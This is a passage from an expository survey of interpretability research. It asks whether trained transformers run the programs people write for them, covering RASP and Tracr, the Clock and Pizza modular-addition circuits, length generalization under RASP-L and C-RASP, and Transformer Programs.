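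To distinguish the candidates, Li and colleagues predicted what certain measurements would show for each. In one test, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, copied in some of the model's internal states from the original sequence, and checked whether the original answer came back. They copied the states for all positions up to a certain point, one layer at a time. Under the associative algorithm, the number of positions they need to copy to restore the answer roughly doubles with each layer. Under the even-or-odd variant, this holds only if the old and new first rearrangements are both even or both odd. Otherwise, beyond the first few layers, only copying the whole sequence brings the original answer back with full confidence.

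They also trained simple classifiers to read information off the internal states. A classifier for the final order should improve with depth in the same way under both algorithms, so its accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. To distinguish them, one can use a classifier for whether the order is even or odd, which should become perfect after a fixed number of layers under the variant.

Chance largely determined which algorithm a model learned, although Li and colleagues could influence this by first training the model on another task that encouraged or discouraged the use of even and odd. Which algorithm the model learned sometimes mattered a good deal for long sequences, because models seem to have trouble learning a reliable version of the pairwise step in the even-or-odd variant.

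This is a mixed result for the inference. The associative algorithm began as an existence proof, and some trained models turned out to run it, which is about the best outcome a defender of the inference could hope for. However, the proof applied equally to the models that learned the variant. A transformer with enough layers can also run a one-at-a-time program, but none of the models seems to have learned one. Knowing which programs were possible gave Li and colleagues a list of hypotheses to test, but they had to add to it after looking inside the models.

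### When do two networks run the same program?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. That method splits a hard remainder problem into easier ones. For example, if a number leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, its remainder after division by 91, which is 7 × 13, can only be 10.

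Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use a looser method. Each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain stretch of neighbouring numbers on a circle with a given frequency, whereas the exact method would use numbers that share a remainder. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups. When the network combines several frequencies, only one number fits them all well.

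McCracken and colleagues have good evidence that this description covers a wide range of networks. In the first layer, the input to most neurons is close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Under many different training conditions, they could replace the neurons with simple waves of this sort without lowering the network's accuracy. The theory also implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they observed this in Clock, Pizza and plain MLP architectures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features, and compare this to a well-known graph search method that a programmer can write with different data structures.

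In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked at the inputs to all the MLP neurons that share a frequency. If the Clock network adds angles before the MLP, these inputs should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as one would expect of the Pizza, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock's circle can't arise if the neurons have the simple wave form and satisfy certain symmetry conditions.

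If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the Clock is a good example of how the inference fails. It's a natural program for a person to write and it fits into a transformer, but the trained transformers that people thought were running it are doing something else. The shared disc alone doesn't explain why the final scores depend strongly on a−b in one kind of network and much less in the other. They also found that a plain MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, rather than already added together, forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) where the other networks form a disc.

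A general test for whether two networks run the same program would help settle disputes like this one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose one that doesn't require knowing the program. They define an interpretation as a program that explains a network, and call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

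Nobody can list all the networks that implement a program, so Sun and Toneva work with samples. They take one network and make a variant of it by changing parts that don't matter for the task, on the assumption that the variant still runs the same program. They then ask whether the original's internal states are more like its variant's or more like those of the second network. Two networks count as alike if a linear transformation can turn the states of each into those of the other with little error. If both networks run the same program, the variant should be the closer one only about half the time. Let p₁ be how often this happens when they start from the first network, and p₂ how often it happens when they start from the second. Their measure, congruity, is:

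1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0.

They first tried the measure on networks whose programs they knew. The task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They put together six RASP programs for it:

| Program | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort, subtract neighbours, check that all the differences are equal |
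| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position to it, check that all the results are equal |
| 3 | Sort, interleave the list with its own reverse, add neighbours, check that all the sums are equal |
| 4 | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check for two equal numbers in the list, then add neighbours and compare the results |
| 6 | Replace each number by how many others are smaller, check for repeats |

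Sun and Toneva class programs 1 to 4 as sorting and programs 5 and 6 as counting. Some of the programs don't agree on every input. As described, program 1 would also accept a list of ten 3s, since all the differences are 0. Only ten of the ten billion possible lists consist of one number repeated, so a test on random lists would almost certainly miss this.

For each program, they trained 100 networks with a method that forces a network to follow a given program. The networks had between 2 and 6 layers and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The measure therefore reflected both the broad difference between sorting and counting and the smaller differences among programs that all begin by sorting. Because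 the training imposed the programs, the experiment doesn't show which of the six programs networks would learn through ordinary training.

They then applied congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia models use different sets of components to do this. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads that play no part in the task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two of the cross-family pairings scored higher than the others, for reasons that aren't clear.

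This fits the earlier finding that language models with the same ability can have different mechanisms for it. It's weaker as independent evidence because models in the same family share much of their design and training, which might make their internal states alike whatever algorithm they run.

Congruity values are also hard to compare across experiments. Sun and Toneva measured a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2 predicting the next token and GPT-2 identifying parts of speech. That's higher than the average between two programs that both sort a list, although few people would say the two GPT-2 tasks are more alike than the two list programs. The formula can even give 1 for networks with different programs. Suppose the variants of one network are all nearly identical, while those of the other are scattered widely around them. Then p₁ can be 1 and p₂ can be 0, which gives the same congruity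 of 1 as two values of 0.5.

Sun and Toneva prove a more basic limit. If one may choose any level of description, any two networks with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations, because one can always describe both as a single step from input to output. As with the histogram programs, one has to fix the level first. Congruity does this indirectly, since the researcher decides which changes to a network leave its program intact.

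### Does the number depend on the description?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a similar point about brains in 1999. They argued that Putnam had described hunger coarsely enough that people and octopuses share it, but had described brains finely enough that theirs differ. One could also describe hunger finely, since an octopus and a person look for food in different ways and stop eating for different reasons. Or one could describe brains more coarsely, as neuroscientists do when they identify the same area in several species. If both are described at the same level of detail, Bechtel and Mundale argued, mental states and brain states match up much better, and much of the evidence for multiple realizability disappears.

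For modular addition, the grain clearly does make a difference to the count:

| Description of the network | Which networks fit it |
|---|---|
| It adds with modulus 59 | Every accurate network |
| It puts the numbers on circles and combines several frequencies to single out the answer | Clock and Pizza |
| It multiplies coordinates to add the two angles | Clock only |
| It takes the midpoint and doubles the angle | Pizza only |
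| It takes the midpoint and doubles the angle, mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 | Some Pizza networks |

In effect, McCracken and colleagues prefer the description in the second row, while Zhong and colleagues prefer those in the third and fourth. Both groups can be right about what they describe, setting aside the doubt about whether trained networks ever run the Clock.

However, this doesn't justify the inference, because anyone who writes a program has already chosen a level of detail. Someone who compiles the Clock and concludes that trained networks run it is claiming that those networks add the angles by multiplying. If a network runs the Clock, then with its embeddings reduced to a single circle it should be equally accurate whatever the difference between a and b. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences, so the claim is false of that network,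 even though a less detailed claim would be true of it.

The coarser claim that trained networks combine several frequencies on circles is still informative, since it predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. But the evidence for it comes from the many trained networks that McCracken and colleagues examined, not from compiling the Clock. The claim may well not fit the networks with non-circular embeddings.

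How detailed a description should be depends on what one wants to know about the network. Knowing that it combines circles is enough to estimate how many frequencies it needs for a larger modulus, but not to predict which sums it will get wrong after damage to its embeddings. That prediction requires knowing whether it takes midpoints.

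## Does training tend to arrive at the program a person would write?

If training usually arrived at the program a person would write, it wouldn't matter much that other programs can do the same task. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues made a first comparison between the attention learned by transformers they had trained on their eight tasks and the attention that each RASP program specifies. The two appeared to match on one task, the histogram with a start token, but matched only partly on reversing a string and not at all on the other six.

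In the RASP program for reversal, the first head attends evenly to the whole input and averages a value that is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. The average is 1/n, where n is the input's length, and an MLP takes the reciprocal to get n. The second head then makes position i attend to position n − i − 1. On "abcde", for example, position 0 fetches the letter at position 4. In the trained transformer, the second head did exactly this, but the first head put more of its attention on the last position. This may be because the last position's number is n − 1, so attending to it could give the length more directly. Weiss and colleagues say only that the network seems to have learned a different way of computing the length.

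Even a full match between attention maps is weak evidence that a network runs the program. An attention map shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or what the MLP does with it. For example, a network could have the same attention as the histogram program but swap the values, giving the start token 0 and the letters 1. Its head would output n/(1+n) instead of 1/(1+n), which is 2/3 instead of 1/3 at the first b of "b a b c", and an MLP could recover the count from that just as well. Changing the head's output to 1/4 would tell the two networks apart, because 1/4 corresponds to a count of 3 in the histogram program but to no whole-number count in the other network.

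### The RASP-L conjecture

Another kind of evidence comes from length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, a group of researchers, mostly at Apple, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize in this way under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short program in RASP-L, their restricted dialect of RASP, describes how.
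3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L restricts all numbers to small integers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with them, such as the n − i − 1 in the reversal program. The researchers reasoned that if a network learns position encodings for such arithmetic on sequences of 20 tokens, they probably won't work on sequences of 50.

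They tried seven tasks, and the results divided as the conjecture predicts:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string with no repeated tokens | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
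| Sort | Yes | Strong at length 50 if trained up to 35 or more |
| Copy a string of two tokens | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The researchers call the conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts what a network will do but not how. They explicitly don't claim that training finds weights close to the compiled ones. But as a possible explanation, they offer the stronger idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. If this were true, compiling the shortest program for a task would be a good guide to how trained transformers do it.

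The researchers tested this idea on a task where two simple rules fit the training data equally well. The network takes 20 bits and outputs whether all of them are 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a network could ignore them and still answer correctly. The shortest RASP-L program is a single line that checks for a 0 anywhere, and ignoring the last five bits would make it longer. When the researchers put a 0 among those five bits, the trained transformer was right every time. A rival theory, in which networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, predicts that the transformer would ignore those bits.

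For the counting task, the researchers also checked whether the network follows each step of the program. The program finds the most recent prompt, reads the first and last number from it, then adds 1 to its latest output until it reaches the last number. To test this, they fed the trained networks random sequences in place of sensible counts. The networks almost always began with the right number and added 1 to whatever number came before, but they were less reliable about stopping. Those trained on short sequences sometimes ran past the end, and some stopped too early, much like the networks that Zavoral and colleagues trained to copy strings.

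This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it rules out networks that only continue familiar sequences. But it is still evidence only about outputs. For example, a network could find the two numbers by looking for the marker before them or the marker after them, and both methods would give the same answers on any normal prompt.

### What can be proved about longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replaced RASP-L, which nobody had fully formalized, with an extended version of C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true/false values. The only facts about position it can use are local ones, such as "just before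 this position", and periodic ones, such as "every third position". For example, a program can check whether a string contains "ab" by counting every b that comes right after an a and testing whether the count is at least one.

For each length n, the idealized learner considers all transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2. From these it chooses a transformer Tₙ with nearly the lowest possible penalty R:

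R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T)

Here inf R(T) is the greatest lower bound on the penalties of all transformers that fit. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a few similar quantities. One term discourages attention between distant positions that never occur together in training. The theorem implies that if a C-RASP program computes the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n, even though the learner checked only inputs up to length n/2.

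The proof works because the penalty stays bounded, and the transformers within the bound can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches that input's length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Real training has no such penalty and doesn't see every input, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. In experiments, though, C-RASP predicted the results of ordinary training very well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Their tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer strings on the 13 but not on the other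 four.

In one of the failures, the task was to recognize strings of the letters a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. A person would probably write a program that stores the latest letter other than e in one variable. Recurrent networks do well on this kind of task, but transformers trained on this one did not generalize. The programs that are short when a person writes them may therefore be a poor guide to what transformers learn.

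Later work has strengthened the link between C-RASP and generalization. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, and the existence of a program again predicted which languages trained transformers would generalize on. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general formula can give the length of training inputs required. This is because no algorithm can decide in general whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent. If there were a computable length by which any two different programs of a given size must have disagreed, one could decide equivalence by trying all strings up to that length. Two fairly small programs can therefore agree on every string short enough to test in practice and still compute different functions.

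### From generalizing to running the program

A network that learned from strings of up to 50 tokens and is still right at 150 can't be relying on a table of memorized answers, so it seems to have a general method. That method could be the short program, which is the simplest general method known, but length generalization alone doesn't show that it is.

Only the last step is unproved. The one-head and two-head histogram programs are both correct at every length, so a network's success on long strings can't show which one it runs. The same is true of the two ways of sorting if the alphabet is small.

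The theorem doesn't close this gap, because it guarantees only the learner's outputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the idealized learner as converging to a single underlying algorithm, but the proof works even if several correct algorithms remain. The learner's choice among them depends on R, which penalizes layers, heads and large weights but not lines of code. A longer program that needs fewer layers could well have the lower penalty.

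In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), researchers doubt that short programs are easy to learn in general. They accept that a small transformer has some chance of finding a short RASP program, but they expect a large one to run a chaotic mixture of many computations until it finds one worth improving. Others have proved that training reaches a particular written construction, but only for simplified transformers and special tasks. The Apple group leaves open whether a trained transformer resembles a compiled program internally. Settling this requires examining the insides of networks that generalize, for instance by extracting programs from them.

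### Many ways to match brackets

Nested brackets are a good test case because most programmers would solve the problem the same way. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The standard program keeps a stack, a list from which it always removes the latest item first. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when its matching closing bracket arrives. One would expect a transformer to have a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention of this kind.

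Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can do the task with no such head, even if its second layer attends equally to everything. The first layer computes the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket contribute opposite vectors, which cancel out. On "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel, leaving the round one, so the MLP can identify ")" as the valid closing bracket. Layer normalization restores the scale, so the remaining signal doesn't fade as the string grows. This works for strings of any length if there is a limit on how deeply brackets can nest.

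They also proved that, under mild conditions, some cancellation of this kind is necessary in two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. If a matched pair left even a small remainder, adding enough copies of the pair would produce remainders that outweighed the rest of the string, and the network could no longer tell which bracket was still open. Many different attention patterns satisfy this requirement, and most of them look nothing like a stack.

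Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and nesting up to four deep. All predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't have stack-like attention. They then compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, by summing the squared differences between their attention maps on the same string. Over 40 starts, this sum averaged 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied each bracket's type and depth in a particular encoding. Other encodings or learning rates changed the attention patterns.

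These results are strong evidence against expecting a trained transformer to attend the way the stack program does. They don't show that each network runs a different algorithm, because attention maps can't establish whether networks share one. Networks with very different attention could all be cancelling matched pairs. The networks also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they aren't counterexamples to the claim that networks which generalize run a short program. The proof about equal attention is stronger evidence against that claim, because it gives a second general method for a task where the stack seemed the obvious one.

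### Shortcuts

For many tasks, the natural program is a loop that updates a stored state with each new symbol. An automaton is a machine that works this way with a fixed set of possible states. A transformer would need one layer per symbol to imitate the loop, just as it would need one layer per rearrangement to follow a shuffle step by step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how shallow transformers manage such tasks. They define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length.

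They proved that every automaton has a reasonably small shortcut, by adapting the associative algorithm for following a shuffle. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a large class of automata, it needn't grow at all. A theorem from algebra splits these automata into two kinds of simple part, counters that wrap around and memories that can be reset, and a single layer can handle either kind. The automaton that tracks the order of five objects is not in this class.

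Some shortcuts are even shallower. In one example, a robot on a row of squares with a wall at each end is given a list of left and right moves, and stays put when it hits a wall. The obvious program follows the robot move by move. Liu and colleagues found a solution with two layers, however many squares and moves there are. It finds the last time the robot was at a wall, then adds up the later moves, which no wall blocks.

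Shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way on a wide variety of automata learned shortcuts. This is remarkable because the algebraic theorem shows only that the parts exist, not how to find them. But the learned shortcuts did poorly on inputs from outside the training distribution, including longer ones, and the transformers did worse than recurrent networks when supervision was limited.

A loop can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s, at any length by flipping one bit whenever it reads a 1. A shallow transformer can instead use a shortcut, in which an attention head finds the number of 1s and an MLP computes whether that number is odd. If the training strings never contain more than 50 ones, the shortcut may fail at 51, because the training data doesn't determine the MLP's output for that count.

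Someone who expected a transformer to learn the loop would therefore be wrong. But RASP has no loops of variable length, so a person writing in RASP would use a shortcut too. For some tasks, then, the program a person would write in RASP can still indicate what a transformer learns. This doesn't hold for parity, which takes only two short lines of RASP to count the 1s and take the remainder after dividing by 2. Networks trained on parity without intermediate steps did not learn to do this for longer strings, and in the Apple group's experiments they couldn't even fit the training data.

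### Comparing a written program with trained networks

A written program can help explain why a trained network fails. *ALTA* (2024) introduces a language and compiler that support loops by using the same weights in every layer of the transformer and letting the number of layers depend on the input. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads, and a function for the MLP to compute. The compiler can produce only a small fraction of the possible weights. It has little support for numerical computation and none for probabilistic outputs, so training may easily arrive at a network that the compiler could not produce.

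The framework also includes an interpreter that executes the program symbolically and produces a trace, a record of intermediate values that can serve as training data. Transformers can learn some solutions from traces that they miss in ordinary training. In such cases, the network was evidently large enough for the program, but training on correct answers alone didn't find it. Success with traces is weak evidence of what the network would otherwise have learned, because the traces show which steps to take.

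*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) compares a RASP program with transformers trained from scratch on a language task. The task is to translate an English sentence into a logical form that states who did what. The program labels each word with its possible parts of speech, applies 19 flat patterns that attention heads could match, and has some general rules for prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. It doesn't use trees of nested phrases, as linguists usually do to analyse sentences. Each of the 19 patterns corresponds to particular sentences in the training data.

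The study calls the patterns learnable because the data include an example of each one. This shows that the data contain the necessary information, but not that gradient descent extracts it in this form.

The study focuses on prepositional phrases that are attached to objects in the training data but to subjects in the test. In "the cake on the plate burned", a network that takes the noun nearest to the verb as its subject would identify the plate as what burned. The written program needs a rule for skipping the phrase. Such errors would suggest that a trained network has the flat patterns without that rule, which is more informative than a low score. However, other methods could produce the same errors, so the errors can support but not confirm a hypothesis about the network's program.

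### When the written program becomes more likely

Varied training data make a general program more likely, mainly by ruling out programs that work only on the training inputs. In the Apple group's counting task, networks that saw sequences of only one length didn't generalize at all. Adding random numbers rarely requires a long chain of carries, as in 381 + 619, so a network can do well in training without learning to handle one. When the researchers made long chains common in the training data, the networks learned to add longer numbers in the usual order of digits, as long as each digit came with a label marking its place.

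How long the training inputs must be depends on the program. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) considers two-layer C-RASP programs from a restricted class, with at most K heads and numbers no larger than T. It derives a sufficient length that grows as a power of T, with an exponent proportional to K. For another part of C-RASP, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest program. In practice, training may therefore fail to find long programs, even ones that would generalize perfectly.

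A network also needs enough layers for the program, but having enough doesn't ensure that it learns that program, as the two-layer sorting networks showed. Changing the format of the task can help by making each step simpler. When adding numbers with labelled digits and writing the answer from right to left, a network needs only the previous output digit and the matching input digits to work out the carry. Most networks trained this way on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. For parity, the networks wrote down the running result after each 1, and all those trained on up to 40 bits were perfect at 50. But intermediate steps don't always help. For finding the most frequent token, a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but has no short RASP-L program lowered accuracy.

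The most direct method is to supervise the steps. The attention penalty that Weiss and colleagues used on the double histogram also worked on sorting and on listing tokens by frequency, with accuracy above 99% on both. Wen and colleagues used a milder penalty, which only discouraged a network from changing its predictions when matched brackets were added to the front of the string. The networks cancelled matched pairs more fully and did better on long strings, though the penalty did not require them to imitate a stack. Liu and colleagues also guided transformers to the step-by-step solution by training them to write out intermediate states and to favour recent ones. In each case the researchers had to know at least part of the solution before they could train for it.

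## What is the difference between constructing an implementation and finding one?

If researchers build a program into a network, they can't then claim to have discovered that the network runs it. Constructing an implementation and finding one are easy to confuse because the finished networks can look alike. A transformer that counts letters by computing 1/(1+n) may have weights from Tracr, from training with a penalty for departing from the program, or from ordinary training. Its match with the program is evidence of what ordinary training produces only in the last case.

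Searching falls between constructing an implementation and finding one. A researcher might try many settings of the weights, many programs, or many ways of matching a program's variables to a network's states, and stop when something fits. With enough options to try, a search will find a fit for almost any network. A fit is a discovery only if the search would probably have failed had the network worked differently.

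When researchers claim that a network implements a program, it helps to ask what they fixed beforehand, what they optimised, and whether their procedure could have failed. The reason for a failure also matters. If training gets stuck, for example, the cause may lie more in the training method than in the program.

| Procedure | What researchers fix | What they optimise | What failure could mean | What success shows |
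|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The program | Nothing | The compiler can't handle the program | Some weights run the program |
| Compressing a compiled network | The program and most of the weights | One matrix | Too little space, or training got stuck | A smaller network gives the same answers |
| Training a network that can only be a program | The language | The program | No program in the language does the task, or training missed it | Training can find some program that does the task |
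| Interchange intervention training | The program, and which component holds which variable | The weights | The network is too small, or training got stuck | Training can make a network run the program |
| Searching for an alignment map | The network and the program | The map between their states | The network doesn't run the program, or the search missed the match | The states match under some permitted map |
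| Decompiling | The network | The program | The network runs no program in the language, or the decompiler missed it | A program fits the network, as far as anyone has checked |

Only alignment search and decompiling start with a finished network, so only they can show which program an ordinarily trained network runs. But they can succeed too easily, for instance if the map between program states and network states can be arbitrarily complicated. Compiling starts with a program, so Tracr produces the same weights for a histogram program whether or not any trained transformer counts that way.

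### Does the program survive compression?

After gradient descent changes a compiled network, someone has to check that it still runs the program. Lindner and colleagues knew what each of the 14 directions in their fraction network represented, so they could see what compression did to them. With 8 dimensions available, the learned matrix mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables the program needs, such as the marker for whether a token is an x and the running fraction. It dropped the unneeded directions for the other letters and stored the positions along overlapping directions. The compressed network still seems to run the program.

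The sorting network switched to a different encoding. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for compression, because the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what each part of the network holds.

*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a master's thesis, compressed transformers compiled from many randomly generated programs to half as many dimensions. When training penalized only differences between the outputs of corresponding layers, the compressed networks agreed with the originals about 70% of the time on average, and some never agreed. The compression matrix had discarded the directions that hold the program's final answer, probably because no later layer uses them. Adding a penalty for wrong answers raised agreement to 97.8%.

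Baker also tried an easier problem, with no compression and a starting matrix that was correct except for some added noise. Training reduced the noise but didn't remove it. Baker suspects this is because ordinary inputs use too little of a compiled network at a time. When random vectors replaced those inputs, the matrix did become correct. So gradient descent may not reach the compiled solution even when it starts very close to it.

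### Networks that can only be programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, use training to find a program. They restrict a transformer so that they can convert it directly into code after training. As in Tracr's networks, each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and a table pairs each query value with a single key value. The head copies from the nearest matching position, or from the start token if nothing matches. Other heads count matches, and each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs.

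Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it can't directly choose which variable a head should read. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option a probability and train the probabilities, while gradually making the network's choices more definite. After training, they keep the most likely options and write them out as a Python program that gives the same answers as the final network.

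They tried this on tasks from Weiss and colleagues, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The line counts below are for the simplified code and include some standard library functions.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 713 |
| Histogram | 100% | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |
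| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 733 |

In RASP, the histogram takes two lines and sorting distinct numbers takes four. The learned programs are longer partly because they write out every case, but their methods differ too. In a smaller sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the string and to a 4 from positions further along. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first or second place. Where the RASP program computes each number's place, this one combines many such rules of thumb, and it gets more than 99% of tokens right.

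Training sometimes arrived at a familiar solution. In one task, the network reads a sequence such as "a1b2b2a" and has to output the number that followed the last letter earlier in the sequence, here 1. The learned program had two layers with one head each and got every test example right. Its first head copies the previous token to each position, and its second finds the number that came after the same letter. Researchers had already found this arrangement, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

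Friedman and colleagues showed that training failed to find a program for reversing strings, even though one existed. They wrote a two-layer program in their own language that reverses strings of any length by finding the end of the string, computing which position each token should come from, and fetching that token. When they trained a network of the right size on strings of up to 16 tokens, its accuracy was only about 24%.

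To find out what was going wrong, they set parts of the network to the correct solution by hand. When they set both attention heads and the choice of inputs to the MLP, two of three training runs found the rest and reached 99.9% accuracy, while the third reached 80.8%. When they left the second head's matching table to training, accuracy was between 18.5% and 40.3%. When they left only the MLP to training, it was about 95%. The difficulty was evidently in finding the right attention patterns. The experiment shows that gradient descent can miss a short, correct program even when every candidate is a program. Ordinary training may not have the same difficulty, since it doesn't have to end in discrete choices.

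In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a similar design, the Discrete Transformer, that works on numbers. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small MLP takes two numbers and produces one. After training, they test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each MLP, they use a search program to find a formula that fits its inputs and outputs.

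The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. These included adding the last two numbers, computing parity and adding with modulus 3. The lowest accuracy was 0.02, on a task called magnetic. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the high success rate partly reflects the choice of tasks. They also extracted close approximations for five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object.

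They could also change which program the network learned. In one task, the answer is the larger of the current number x and the previous number p. The network normally learned this formula, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

max(x, p) = p + ReLU(x − p)

When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it instead learned an attention head that finds the larger number and copies it. In another task, called spring, the network usually learned to compute each output y from the current input x and the two previous outputs:

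yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When they hid the two previous outputs, it learned a different rule:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The second rule follows from the first. Applying the first rule to yₜ₋₁ gives yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁, and substituting this into the rule for yₜ cancels the two yₜ₋₂ terms.

### Why a learned program doesn't explain an ordinary transformer

A program learned by a restricted network describes that network exactly or nearly so, but it may not describe an unrestricted transformer as accurately. The experiment with the larger of two numbers produced two accurate networks with different programs, and their accuracy doesn't show which program, if either, a standard transformer would use.

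The restrictions can also rule out operations that an ordinary transformer uses, or permit operations that it lacks. The counting heads in Friedman and colleagues' networks add up matches in one step, so a program built from them leaves out the part of counting that is hard for a standard transformer, whose heads can only average.

Two equally accurate networks can still give different answers, because they can make different mistakes. The scores also differed when Friedman and colleagues tested networks on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The Transformer Program found 71.8% of the names and the best standard transformer found 62.7%, with about the same share of false alarms, so the program can't be a full account of what that standard transformer does. On most of the larger versions of the RASP tasks, the standard transformers did better, by more than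 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

Even a simplified version of the same network can mislead. In another 2023 paper, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and different colleagues trained ordinary transformers on nested brackets and code completion. They then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by keeping only the main directions of variation or by grouping similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs like those in training, but less well on inputs with new structures. Each version sometimes handled new structures that the other didn't.

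Those simplified versions came from the networks they were supposed to explain. A Transformer Program is trained separately, so if it agrees with a standard transformer on familiar inputs, that is even weaker evidence that the two agree on other inputs, and weaker still that they take the same steps.

### Training a network to run a chosen program

Researchers can also choose a program and train a less restricted network to run it. One method uses interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another. In the histogram example, the 1/4 that replaces the 1/3 at the first b of "b a b c" could come from running the network on "b b b c".

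In 2022, Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training method called interchange intervention training. They first decide which component of the network will hold which variable of the program. During training, they make the same replacement in the program and in the network, and adjust the weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs. They also train the network to give the right answers when nothing is replaced.

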